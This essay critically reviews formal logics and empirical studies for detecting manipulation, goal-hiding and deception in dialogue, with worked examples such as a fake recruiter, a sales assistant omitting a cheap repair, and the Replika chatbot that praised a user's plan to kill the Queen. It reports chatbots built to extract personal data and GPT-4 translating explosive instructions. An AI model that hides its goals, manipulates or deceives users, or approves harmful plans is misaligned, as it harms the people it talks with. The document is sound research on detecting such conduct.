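Suppose a man posing as a recruiter contacts an engineer and wants the login details for her employer's server. She would refuse if he asked right away, so he first asks about her past achievements, which she says led to her current project. When he asks about that project, she says she can't describe it properly without the files on the company server. He then offers to have the hiring team look at the files directly if she sends him her login.

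| Order | Caring assistant | False recruiter | Score when opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First topic | Grandchildren | Past achievements | 0.55 |
| Second topic | Weekdays at home | Current project | 0.64 |
| Goal | Loneliness | Login details | 0.68 |

The strength function and the two rules use only the base scores and the links, not what a topic is about. If the scores and links stay the same, replacing "loneliness" with "login details" changes none of the calculations. Any test that uses only the graph and its scores must therefore classify the assistant and the recruiter the same way.

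The lower bound doesn't separate them either. Brännström and colleagues include it to respect the person's willingness, but the seeker has raised that willingness by choosing the earlier topics. The recruiter also has a selfish reason to wait until the engineer is ready, since asking for a password too early would make the engineer suspicious.

### What the 2025 paper on social engineering adds

Brännström and Nieves addressed detection in their 2025 workshop paper on social engineering. The version in ESCIM's *Book of Abstracts* (2025) is one paragraph and a list of references. In it, they apply the goal-hiding framework to phishing (deceptive messages that lead victims to disclose sensitive information) and describe the result as "a mathematically grounded method for identifying key conversational shifts where manipulation occurs".

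The argument for the method is that existing machine-learning detectors often lack transparency, which makes it hard to trace the tactics behind an attack. A willingness graph could make them easier to trace. In the recruiter's conversation, it would show the score for login details jumping from 0.10 to 0.68 at the engineer's answer about the company server. An investigator could check that step, and someone could dispute it in court.

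But the abstract gives no example of such an analysis, names no set of conversations, and reports no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. It also does not classify attacks or propose countermeasures. Its references include Sentence-T5, a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Brännström and Nieves may have used it to connect statements with topics, though the abstract does not mention it.

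Nieves and colleagues cite this paper to support their claim about detecting, classifying and mitigating manipulation, but its abstract covers only recognizing and analyzing phishing, which is detection at most. They also list a quantitative method for detecting "subtle influence, drift, or cumulative manipulation" among the challenges still open in 2026, although a willingness score that rises over many turns looks like a candidate for such a method.

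The rest of the published record does not supply what is missing. Brännström lists software prototypes for modelling emotion, motivation and empathy, and for planning electrification routes, but none for dialogue in which a speaker hides its goal. The listing includes no findings from the doctoral thesis, and the university still lists the 2027 journal article without a title.

The workshop paper's setting suggests a more promising use in forensics. The workshop belonged to DigForASP, a research network on digital forensics and the analysis of evidence. A forensic investigator often starts after the damage is done and knows what the victim gave away. In that case, *g* is known, so there is no need to test 20 candidates, and the graph can help explain how the conversation reached that point. It would not prove that the seeker planned the route, since an honest recruiter and a talkative engineer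 could reach the same subject by chance.

### How well language models extract information

The best evidence that chatbots can draw out private information is a randomised controlled trial with 502 participants, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025). Some participants talked to ordinary chatbots, and others to chatbots with hidden instructions to collect personal information using one of several strategies. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information. The most effective strategies made disclosure part of a social exchange in which the chatbot offered empathy and support. These strategies also kept participants' sense of risk low.

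This supports one assumption behind the goal-hiding framework, that people disclose more to a seeker who first makes them comfortable. But the trial compared conversation styles and did not test whether moving gradually from topic to topic works better than asking directly. Nobody has yet shown that a rising willingness score predicts disclosure by real people.

Other studies replace the victim with a second language model, which is cheaper and harms nobody. For *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 1,400 conversations modelled on LinkedIn messages, in which the person making contact poses as a recruiter, a journalist, a funder or an academic collaborator. One model wrote both sides of 840 conversations, while in the other 560 one copy played the person making contact and another played the target.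 Half of the conversations had malicious instructions and half had benign ones.

Ai and colleagues then examined malicious conversations between two copies of the model. Only 8.8 per cent of the targets refused to give away any sensitive information when the malicious intent was clear to human readers, and 10.5 per cent refused when it was somewhat ambiguous. The rest gave up information, some after hesitating. Offers of research funding worked best, while targets were more careful with journalists.

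These rates describe how GPT-4-Turbo behaves when it plays a target. The researchers told it to act like a typical person with no training in spotting such attacks, and language models tend to be cooperative anyway. GPT-4-Turbo also judged whether the targets had been deceived. The model dates from 2023, so a newer one might attack more skilfully or refuse to attack.

The conversations are also a poor test of goal-hiding. Ai and colleagues report that the attackers usually began collecting sensitive information early on, most often dates of birth, full names and identity numbers. A detector could therefore do well on these conversations without recognizing a speaker who waits before asking for what it wants.

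*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, comes closer. It contains 1,350 ten-turn conversations, 900 malicious and 450 benign, in which an attacker poses as a recruiter, funder or journalist to obtain personal details, financial information, and patents or trademarks. The study argues that defenders focus too much on the moment when sensitive information is disclosed, because attackers often spend the first conversation building trust for a later one. It therefore also counts an attack as successful if the attacker has only won the victim's trust. Two people and GPT-4o-mini rated the 900 attacks on a three-point scale with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.80).

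This study also assigned a personality to the model playing the victim. Highly agreeable victims were more likely to fall for an attack, as were highly conscientious victims when the attacker appeared official or professional. The first result agrees with earlier research on people. The second is harder to interpret because the study also cites earlier work that links *low* conscientiousness to vulnerability. A model told to play a conscientious person may simply be very good at following instructions, including the attacker's.

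The two studies also construct their benign conversations differently, which affects what a detector can learn from them. The 2025 study created benign speakers by keeping an attacker's role and deleting the instruction to extract information. A benign recruiter may then have no reason to ask for anything sensitive, so a detector could succeed just by noticing sensitive questions. Ai and colleagues had both attackers and benign speakers ask for sensitive information, so a detector has to consider why the speaker is asking.

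### What could separate kindness from fraud

Ai and colleagues count a conversation as malicious if the seeker wants sensitive information for an illegitimate purpose, and as benign if the seeker's requests are reasonable or there are none. In their examples, two recruiters ask for sensitive information. Laura asks Bruce for his full name, address and date of birth for a background check, and makes sure he can send them securely. Chasity asks James about projects that involve advanced technology, then asks for a government ID and login credentials. The requests differ because a recruiter plausibly needs a date of birth but never needs a password.

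People can often make this distinction. Three annotators read each of 400 conversations, and their majority verdict usually matched the instruction the model had received, with an F1 score of 0.91 (missed cases and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect). The thing requested and the role of the person requesting it, which a willingness graph leaves out, thus carry much of the information about intent.

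The three annotators agreed almost perfectly on the 48 per cent of conversations that all of them found clear (kappa 0.89), but less well on the whole set (kappa 0.63). Real fraudsters are probably harder to spot than these figures suggest, because a model told to write a malicious recruiter may write an obvious one. Chasity relies on flattery, urgency and reassurance, and a more careful attacker could avoid all three.

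Comparing a request with the speaker's role also fails when a well-meaning speaker and a malicious one want the same information. A nurse and a romance fraudster may both want to know whether an elderly woman is lonely. The fraudster can ask about her grandchildren, then her weekdays, then loneliness, in the same words the nurse would use. Their behavior differs only later, when the nurse suggests a lunch club and the fraudster invents an emergency that requires money. Until then, an investigator would need to know who runs the assistant and what happens to the answers to tell them apart.

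The assistant's reaction to a refusal might provide earlier evidence. The framework has the seeker stop if willingness for the goal stays too low, so an assistant that keeps pressing after the woman has changed the subject is no longer following the framework, which would be a reason for suspicion. Stopping is much weaker evidence of good intentions, because a fraudster can also stop and try again later.

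Even fully knowing a speaker's purpose doesn't always settle whether hiding it is kind or harmful. Brännström and colleagues mention criminal interrogations alongside medical assessments as settings where people use such strategies. A detective who talks about football before asking about the night of the crime is hiding a goal from the suspect, and the answer may send the suspect to prison. Whether this is acceptable depends on the law and the suspect's rights as well as the suspect's interests.

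An investigator can avoid some of this trouble by separately recording whether the seeker appears to have postponed a goal, and whether the seeker was entitled to the information and used it as the respondent would have expected. The order of topics can help establish the first, but the second requires evidence about the organisation behind the questions. The nurse's assistant and the romance fraudster would receive the same first label and different second ones. If a detector outputs only the first label, that label should be "goal-hiding", because "manipulation" would also accuse the nurse's assistant.

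## Classifying what the speaker did: lying, bluffing, concealing, manipulating

A willingness graph cannot distinguish a caring assistant from a fraudulent recruiter who follows the same route. In their 2025 logic of manipulation, Brännström and colleagues add each party's beliefs to the graph and call the result a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework with belief (QBAFB). Their framework labels a speaker's statements as truthful, lying or bluffing, and classifies the conversation as manipulation or not.

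### Adding beliefs to the argument graph

Each party has its own QBAFB, written *Q*<sub>a</sub> = (⟨*X*<sub>a</sub>, *R*⁻<sub>a</sub>, *R*⁺<sub>a</sub>, *τ*<sub>a</sub>⟩, *S*<sub>a</sub>) for an agent *a*. The part in angle brackets is an ordinary QBAF, with arguments, attacks, supports and base scores. *S*<sub>a</sub> is a set of *belief atoms*, which record what the agent believes at each time *t*:

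- B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p*): the agent believes argument *p*.
- ¬B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p*): the agent disbelieves *p*.
- B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p* → *q*): the agent believes that *p* attacks *q*.
- B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p* ⇒ *q*): the agent believes that *p* supports *q*.

The single arrow here means an attack, whereas in the 2026 consistency test it meant "if, then". An agent can also disbelieve a link, or have no recorded opinion about an argument. The framework distinguishes disbelief from the absence of belief, and the difference between lying and bluffing depends on this distinction.

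Beliefs can be about other beliefs. For example, B<sub>a</sub><sup>3</sup>(B<sub>b</sub><sup>4</sup>(*p*)) means that *a* believes at step 3 that *b* will believe *p* at step 4. Brännström and colleagues treat this as *a*'s intention that *b* should believe *p*. However, their formal definition of belief atoms covers only an agent's own beliefs about arguments and links. Strictly speaking, it excludes the nested beliefs needed to decide whether an agent is manipulating another.

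### How a belief changes from one step to the next

Three rules update the belief atoms. The symbol ∧ means "and", ⊃ means "if, then", and *not* means that the set contains no such atom.

- **Belief change for attacks (BCA):** B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p*) ∧ B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p* → *q*) ∧ *not* B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*r* ⇒ *q*) ⊃ ¬B<sub>a</sub><sup>t+1</sup>(*q*). An agent that believes *p*, believes that *p* attacks *q*, and believes in no support for *q* will disbelieve *q* at the next step.
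- **Belief change for supports (BCS):** B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p*) ∧ B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*p* ⇒ *q*) ∧ *not* B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(*r* → *q*) ⊃ B<sub>a</sub><sup>t+1</sup>(*q*). An agent that believes *p*, believes that *p* supports *q*, and believes in no attack on *q* will believe *q* at the next step.
- **Inertia:** a belief or disbelief carries over to the next step unless something changes it.

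Suppose the customer with the broken washing machine believes that a technician costs 180 euros and that this counts against a repair. If she believes that nothing counts in favour of a repair, then by BCA she will disbelieve that a repair is worthwhile at the next step. But if she also thinks that the machine's good condition would count in favour, neither axiom applies, and her opinion stays the same by inertia. This happens even if one of the reasons is very weak, because the axioms don't account for strength. Most real decisions involve reasons on both sides, so the axioms would often leave opinions unchanged.

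The framework also has no rule for how hearing something new changes a person's beliefs, so the investigator must enter whether the customer believes the assistant's figure of 180 euros.

A separate calculation gives the *believed strength* of an argument *x* for agent *b* at time *t*, written *δ*-DBS(*x*)<sub>b</sub><sup>t</sup>. It starts from the agent's graph and removes any link that the agent disbelieves. It then adds the belief atoms as arguments, so that believing *x* supports *x* and disbelieving *x* attacks it. A strength function *δ* turns the result into a number. Brännström and colleagues count a belief as changed when its strength crosses a threshold *θ*, set between 0 and 1, in either direction.

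The framework therefore has two tests of belief, the atoms and the strengths. The atoms affect the strengths, but no rule makes the strengths affect the atoms, so the two tests can give different results.

### The labels

In the definitions below, *a* is the speaker under suspicion and *b* is the listener. The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in".

| Label | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
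| Truthful about *p* | B<sub>a</sub>(*p*) ∈ *S*<sub>a</sub> | The speaker believes what it says |
| Lying about *p* | ¬B<sub>a</sub>(*p*) ∈ *S*<sub>a</sub> | The speaker disbelieves what it says |
| Bluffing about *p* | B<sub>a</sub>(*p*) ∉ *S*<sub>a</sub> and ¬B<sub>a</sub>(*p*) ∉ *S*<sub>a</sub> | The speaker has no belief either way |
| Concealing *p* relative to *q* | A chain *r*<sub>1</sub> = *q*, …, *r*<sub>k</sub> = *p* with *k* > 2, where *S*<sub>b</sub> contains a link from each *r*<sub>l+1</sub> to *r*<sub>l</sub> but neither *p* → *q* nor *p* ⇒ *q* | The listener accepts every step from *p* to *q* but does not connect *p* with *q* directly |
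| Intent about *p* | B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup>(B<sub>b</sub><sup>t+1</sup>(*p*)) | The speaker believes that the listener will believe *p* next |
| Belief change in *p* | *δ*-DBS(*p*)<sub>b</sub><sup>t</sup> < *θ* < *δ*-DBS(*p*)<sub>b</sub><sup>t+1</sup>, or the reverse | The strength of *p* for the listener crosses the threshold |
| Successful manipulation | Belief change, intent and concealment hold for some argument that both agents have | All three conditions are met together |

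The honesty labels depend on what the speaker believes, whatever the facts are. They also play no part in the verdict on manipulation.

Defining intent as prediction makes it very broad. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows a standard account by Cohen and Levesque from 1990, in which intention is "choice with commitment" and agents need not intend every side effect they expect. An honest assistant that quotes a technician's price may foresee that the customer will find repairs expensive, and a QBAFB counts that foresight as intent even if the assistant did not choose its answer for that reason.

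### The chatbot and the plan to kill the Queen

The only worked example in the 2025 abstract is a short excerpt from the messages of the man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Brännström and colleagues reduce it to four arguments, each with a base score of 0.3:

- *purpose*: it is the user's purpose to assassinate the Queen.
- *wise*: this is very wise.
- *why*: the user's question "Why's that?"
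- *trained*: the user is very well trained.

*Wise* supports *purpose*, *why* attacks *wise*, and *trained* attacks *why*. The threshold is also 0.3. The table below shows the strength of *purpose* for the user and, in the last column, the source of each change in the user's beliefs.

| Time | Move | Strength | Labels given by Brännström and colleagues | Where the user's beliefs come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
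| 0 | User opens *purpose* | 0.2 | User is lying | Assumption: he disbelieves *purpose* and *wise* |
| 1 | Chatbot asserts *wise* | 0.2 | Chatbot is lying; user comes to believe *wise* | Entered by hand |
| 2 | User asserts *why* | 0.8 | User is truthful; he comes to believe *purpose* | BCS gives *purpose*; *why* and its attack are entered by hand |
| 3 | Chatbot asserts *trained* | 0.4 | Chatbot is bluffing and concealing, with intent about *wise* | BCA removes *wise*; *trained* and its attack are entered by hand |
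| 4–5 | Both close | 0.8 | User believes *wise* again; successful manipulation | BCA removes *why*; the return of *wise* is entered by hand |

Inertia alone would have left the user still disbelieving *wise* at time 1. He believes it because the chatbot said it, which is a reasonable assumption about him but does not follow from the axioms.

The next two changes do follow. At time 1 the user believes *wise*, believes that it supports *purpose*, and believes in no attack on *purpose*, so BCS makes him believe *purpose* at time 2. At time 2 he believes *why*, believes that it attacks *wise*, and believes in no support for *wise*, so BCA makes him disbelieve *wise* at time 3.

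The verdict depends on the user believing *wise* again at time 4, which conflicts with the published example's own axioms. At time 3 the user still believes *why*, and nothing has made him give up the link from *why* to *wise*. Inertia therefore preserves the link, and BCA makes him disbelieve *wise* at time 4. Even without that link, inertia would carry over his disbelief from time 3. The chatbot does not assert *wise* again either, since the remaining moves only close the conversation. Brännström and colleagues simply list *wise* among the user's beliefs at time 4.

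*Trained* defeats the objection *why*, so the claim that *why* attacked should recover. Argumentation theorists call this *defence*, and Brännström and colleagues leave axioms for it to future work. These axioms need to be written with some care, because answering one objection well does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe the original claim. For example, the user could have accepted that he was well trained and still doubted that the plan was wise.

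Recording *trained* as a direct reason for *wise* doesn't help. The user would then believe in both a support for *wise* and an attack on it, so neither axiom would apply and his disbelief would persist by inertia.

### Recalculating the strengths

The abstract does not specify the strength function behind the published numbers. The poster by Brännström and colleagues gives an example function in which supports add their strength and attacks subtract theirs. That function reproduces all five values under three further assumptions: each belief atom has a score of 0.1, no strength falls below 0, and a new link takes effect one step after the user comes to believe it.

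| Time | *wise* | *purpose* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.4, raised to 0 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

The 0.4 that *wise* loses at time 3 is the strength of *why*, and by time 4 *trained* has reduced *why* to 0.

If the axioms determine the user's belief at time 4, the last row changes. His disbelief subtracts 0.1 from *wise*, whereas his belief had added 0.1, so the strength of *wise* is 0.2 and that of *purpose* is 0.6. Because *wise* stays below the threshold of 0.3, no belief changes at the end of the conversation, and the condition for successful manipulation fails. On this reconstruction, the verdict depends entirely on the belief that Brännström and colleagues entered by hand.

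The strength of *purpose* crosses the threshold only once, between times 1 and 2, before the step they label manipulation. Their verdict therefore concerns the user's belief that something is wise. They do not list an intention by the chatbot for him to believe in his purpose.

Several notation slips make the example harder to check. Some of the user's beliefs have the chatbot's subscript. According to the accompanying text, the user asserts *wise*, but that is the chatbot's line. The text also says that the last exchange leads the chatbot to believe *wise*, but in the table the chatbot disbelieves it to the end. These look like typing errors, and readers can usually work out what was meant, but the conflict at time 4 is a problem with the logic itself.

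### What the court found

Brännström and colleagues assume that the user was lying when he said that killing the Queen was his purpose. Hilliard (2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*) found that earlier in 2021 the user had formed the idea of killing her. He bought a crossbow on 9 November, joined the companion app Replika on 2 December, and made the remark about his purpose on 17 December. He had been deceiving almost everyone else, but he wrote in his journal that he had not been lying to the chatbot.

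If the user in the example already believes in his purpose at the start, the belief has strength 0.4 at time 0 and rises to 0.8 after the chatbot approves. Such a rise would be a natural way to represent the view of a psychiatrist for the prosecution, who thought that the chatbot might have "served to bolster and reinforce" the man's intentions. But the belief never falls below the threshold, so it does not count as changed. The experiments on people measured strengthened beliefs as well as flipped ones, and a definition of manipulation probably needs to cover both.

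The choice of excerpt also matters, because leaving out one message can remove a counterargument that the logic would have used. The four arguments come from the BBC report *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, which puts the whole exchange at more than 5,000 messages. On 11 December, the chatbot had told the user that his purpose was to live. Hilliard found that he remembered this in the castle grounds on Christmas Day and abandoned his plan. If the example included this message, and the user believed at time 1 that it counted against *purpose*, BCS would no longer apply, and the axioms would not imply that he believes *purpose* at time 2.

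Even a correct analysis of this exchange would also be only indirect evidence for Nieves and colleagues' 2026 claim, which is about detecting and classifying manipulation in information-seeking dialogue. The user is announcing a plan to an artificial companion he loves, not seeking information, and his only question is why it approves.

### Two meanings of concealment

The Queen example meets the chain condition for concealment because the route from *trained* to *wise* goes through the user's question. He believes that *trained* answers *why* and that *why* challenges *wise*, but the list of his beliefs includes no direct link between *trained* and *wise*. Yet the chatbot offered his training as its reason for calling the plan wise, and someone who asks "Why's that?" normally connects the answer with the original claim. Adding that connection to the user's beliefs removes both the concealment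 and the manipulation.

The 2025 abstract includes the other kind of concealment, withholding an argument, in a possible strategy. The manipulator gets the listener to believe an argument that attacks *q*, and withholds an argument *r* that the listener would accept as support for *q*. In the washing-machine case, *q* is that a repair is worthwhile, the attack is the technician's price, and *r* is that the filter is probably blocked.

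However, the strategy does not work under the axioms. It requires the customer to believe that a blocked filter would support a repair, even though she doesn't know that hers is blocked. But BCA applies only if she doesn't believe in any support for a repair, and the axiom counts this link whether or not she believes the argument at its start. The price of a technician therefore doesn't change her mind. It would if she didn't believe the link, but then the assistant's silence would not fit the description of the strategy.

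The framework also allows only arguments that appear in the conversation, so an investigator can't include the filter, which never appears there. Allowing unstated arguments would solve this. Adding a condition to BCA that the agent must believe the supporting argument as well as the link would solve the other problem.

### Three hard cases

The poster describes belief change, concealment and intent as "necessary and sufficient conditions" for manipulation. That would mean every manipulative conversation meets all three conditions and no innocent conversation does.

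In the original washing-machine conversation, the assistant gives three true reasons for buying a new machine and leaves out the filter. It believes each statement, so it is truthful. If the customer treats each fact as a direct reason to buy, the chain from reason to conclusion has only two members. The definition requires more than two, so nothing counts as concealed and the assistant has not manipulated her. The same conversation can meet the condition if the investigator inserts an intermediate step, such as the claim that the machine is near the end of its life, so the verdict depends on how finely the investigator divides the argument.

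A sincere but mistaken assistant with no sales instruction can meet all three conditions. Because of an error in its notes, it believes that this model has no filter. It tells the customer this, and explains that the pump must therefore have failed and that replacing the pump is expensive. It believes everything it says, so it is truthful even though its information is false. The customer follows each step without linking the missing filter directly to the cost of a repair. Her belief changes, and the assistant expected this, as any speaker who expects to be believed would.

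A teacher who explains a proof also meets these conditions. Suppose a pupil doubts that the angles of a four-sided figure add up to 360 degrees. The teacher points out that a diagonal divides a square into two triangles, so the square's angles are those of the two triangles and add up to twice 180 degrees. The pupil accepts each step and now believes the conclusion, as the teacher intended. Unless the pupil also forms a direct link from the diagonal to the 360 degrees, the teacher has "concealed" the diagonal.

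| Case | Honesty | Belief change | Intent | Concealment by a chain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant that omits the filter | Truthful | Yes | Yes | No, if each reason is direct | Not manipulation |
| Sincere but mistaken assistant | Truthful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Teacher with a proof | Truthful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |

All three verdicts are wrong by the ordinary meaning of manipulation. The chain condition describes how a listener's reasons fit together, and an honest multi-step explanation has the same structure as a dishonest one. The shop assistant hid its motive and a fact, neither of which is a step in the customer's reasoning.

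If manipulation required harm, the teacher would not count as manipulative, since the pupil is better off. The mistaken assistant still could, because it may cost the customer the price of a new machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, philosophers disagree widely about how to tell whether an influence is manipulative, most visibly in the debate over nudges, which are subtle influences meant to help people make better decisions. Requiring harm would settle part of that debate by definition, since a well-meant nudge that did no harm could not be manipulative. It seems better to record harm separately and fix the concealment condition.

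### Beliefs that nobody observed

A more basic objection is that every label in the framework depends on beliefs the investigator has to assume. In the example, the chatbot's "That's very wise" is a lie because Brännström and colleagues assume that the chatbot disbelieved it, not because of anything in the transcript. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it "highly controversial" whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals and intentions in the sense lying requires.

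One reply is that attributing beliefs to a model can help predict its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea on three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produces the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked a model for 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then estimated the model's degree of belief, as a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

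For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in about 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also found that the probabilities that capable models state are fairly good measures of the inferred belief. An investigator could therefore ask the retailer's assistant how likely a blocked filter is, whether it would bet on one, and whether it would send a technician before checking. Consistent answers would justify an entry in *S*<sub>a</sub>.

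The investigator would still have to convert the assistant's degree of belief into one of three labels: lying, bluffing or truthful. When the assistant states that the pump has failed, it is lying if its degree of belief in that statement is 0.05 and truthful if it is 0.95. It is bluffing somewhere in between, but the framework doesn't define the boundaries.

These measurements also depend on the context. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change considerably as it reasons, so the investigator needs the same model, instructions and conversation up to that point. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. In the Queen case, the man asked his chatbot companion on 18 December whether its love was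 a lie. It answered that it was a robot "through and through", but the next day it told him that their love was real, so a single entry for what it believed about its love would be arbitrary.

Intention is harder to measure than belief about a yes-or-no question. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that a tester can apply from outside. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy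 the car. This definition separates intended effects from foreseen ones, whereas the nested beliefs in a QBAFB do not.

A tester can apply the definition to a model by stating in the prompt that the outcome will happen anyway, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat it alone. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised chewing an aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

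The test can also give a wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches an agent's real reasons if the agent always chooses the best action for its goal, however its surroundings change, and switches actions only when it gains by switching. They argue that GPT-4 comes close to meeting these conditions, but the explosives example shows that it can fall well short of them.

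For the retailer's assistant, the tester would add that the customer has already ordered a new machine, then repeat her question about the old one. If the assistant then mentions the filter, this suggests that it left the filter out earlier to secure the sale. The explosives case is a reason to try several wordings before drawing that conclusion.

Another reply is to measure the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's beliefs or intentions. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure called belief misalignment and reports that it matches human judgements of deception more closely than four earlier measures. This approach can cover omissions and needs no theory of what a model believes. But it also covers unintentional deception, so the sincere but mistaken assistant and the retailer's assistant could get the same score.

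A more modest defence of the QBAFB is that it lets an investigator treat the beliefs as assumptions and vary them. In the Queen example, if the chatbot believed that the plan was wise, its statement would be sincere rather than a lie. The published verdict of manipulation would still stand, because it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is honest. But if the chatbot did not expect at time 3 that the user would believe *wise* at time 4, the verdict would fail, even though the conversation was word for word the same. The framework therefore shows which assumption the investigator would need to defend, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot manipulated anyone.

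### The missing filter under two other definitions

One of the sources for the three conditions, *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020), has a quite different structure. It defines manipulation as deliberately using someone as an instrument while making sure they don't know it. *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), a longer article by the same authors, develops the same definition. Their logic, KBE, has operators for what an agent knows (K), what it believes (B), everything its actions lead to (E) and what it brings about deliberately (E<sup>d</sup>). If someone crashes a car for the insurance money and a stranger dies, the death is an effect of the crash (E) but not a deliberate one (E<sup>d</sup>).

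The washing-machine case fits the form they call strong constructive manipulation. With *a* for the assistant, *b* for the customer and *φ* for the purchase, its core is:

E<sub>a</sub><sup>d</sup>(E<sub>b</sub><sup>d</sup>*φ* ∧ ¬K<sub>b</sub>E<sub>a</sub><sup>d</sup>E<sub>b</sub><sup>d</sup>*φ*)

In words, the assistant deliberately causes the customer to buy the machine deliberately, and also deliberately causes her not to know that it deliberately caused the purchase. The formula concerns her action and her ignorance of the assistant's role, so the investigator does not need to divide the assistant's reasons into a chain. The teacher is not a manipulator under this definition, because the pupil knows what a teacher is trying to do.

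The formula has no term for the filter. If the website told customers that its assistant was trying to sell them a new machine, the customer would know about the attempt, and the formula would no longer classify it as manipulation, even if the assistant still never mentioned the filter. KBE also requires deliberate concealment, so it may not apply if the retailer only instructed the assistant to favour sales, since the customer's ignorance may have been an unplanned side effect.

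KBE can still classify the omission as a *credible lie*, which Leturc and Bonnet define as deliberately making someone believe a statement that one believes to be false, while hiding one's own disbelief. This definition requires no utterance, so an assistant that believes a cheap repair exists and deliberately leaves the customer thinking there is none has told a credible lie, even if everything it said was true. A QBAFB classifies the same assistant as truthful, because the honesty labels apply to the arguments it stated.

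The other definition comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, and describes deception in *structural causal games*, which are diagrams of how the players' decisions affect one another and what each player gains. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, a speaker deceives a listener about *φ* when three things are true:

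1. The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
2. The listener has a false belief about *φ*.
3. The speaker does not believe *φ*.

Here, an agent believes *φ* if it acts as though it had observed that *φ* is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that *φ* is false.

Let *φ* be the claim that the washing machine has no cheap repair. The customer acts as though *φ* were true, and would have cleaned the filter if she had known that *φ* was false, so she has a false belief. If the assistant would have been just as willing to mention the filter once the sale was certain, it intended her purchase. If it recommends a new machine whether or not its notes contain a cheap repair, it does not act on *φ*, so it does not believe *φ*. The omission is therefore deception. It remains deception if the website discloses the sales goal, as long as she still doesn't learn about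 the filter. The sincere but mistaken assistant does not deceive, because it would have mentioned a filter if its notes had shown one.

This definition handles the missing filter best, and the investigator can test its conditions by changing the assistant's notes and instructions. It covers only deception, so it would miss manipulation that creates no false belief. It also needs a complete model of what each side can do and gain. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception in every possible setting of a game, which is closer to what formal verification usually offers than a check of one finished transcript. Each of their two games has one signal and one response, with at most three options per player, and they warn that checking every setting might be infeasible in larger problems.

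Leturc and Bonnet prove that KBE is sound and complete, meaning that its rules derive exactly the formulas that hold in all of its models. Brännström and colleagues give no such result for their axioms. But a proof of soundness and completeness doesn't show that a model describes a real conversation correctly. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, a seller tells a customer that he is "free to check" the quality of a product elsewhere. Leturc and Bonnet describe four possible situations and specify by hand what each party knows in each. In the model, the customer can't tell whether the seller is steering him, and an investigator with only the transcript couldn't either.

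## Comparing logical checks with detectors that read the text

A QBAFB needs an entry for what the speaker believes, which the investigator usually has to assume. Most manipulation detectors estimate whether a conversation is manipulative directly from its text, so nobody has to supply the speaker's beliefs or translate the conversation into logic. These detectors also have measured error rates, which the Umeå frameworks lack.

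### What goes in and what counts as correct

An evaluator can choose between three main kinds of detector.

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | Usual standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | A reply or a whole conversation | A label or a probability | Labels like those on its training examples |
| LLM judge | The same text, with a question or a definition | Yes or no, or a score, often with reasons | Human readers' verdict, or the instruction the speaker received |
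| Comparison with the source | The reply and the information the model had | A score for each fact and for the whole reply | Human readers' verdict on whether the reply deceives |

In the washing-machine case, only a detector that also receives the product notes could find out about the filter.

The standard of correctness matters because different standards can lead to different labels for the same reply. A model instructed to manipulate may do it so badly that no reader notices, and a reply that readers find manipulative may not change the listener's opinion.

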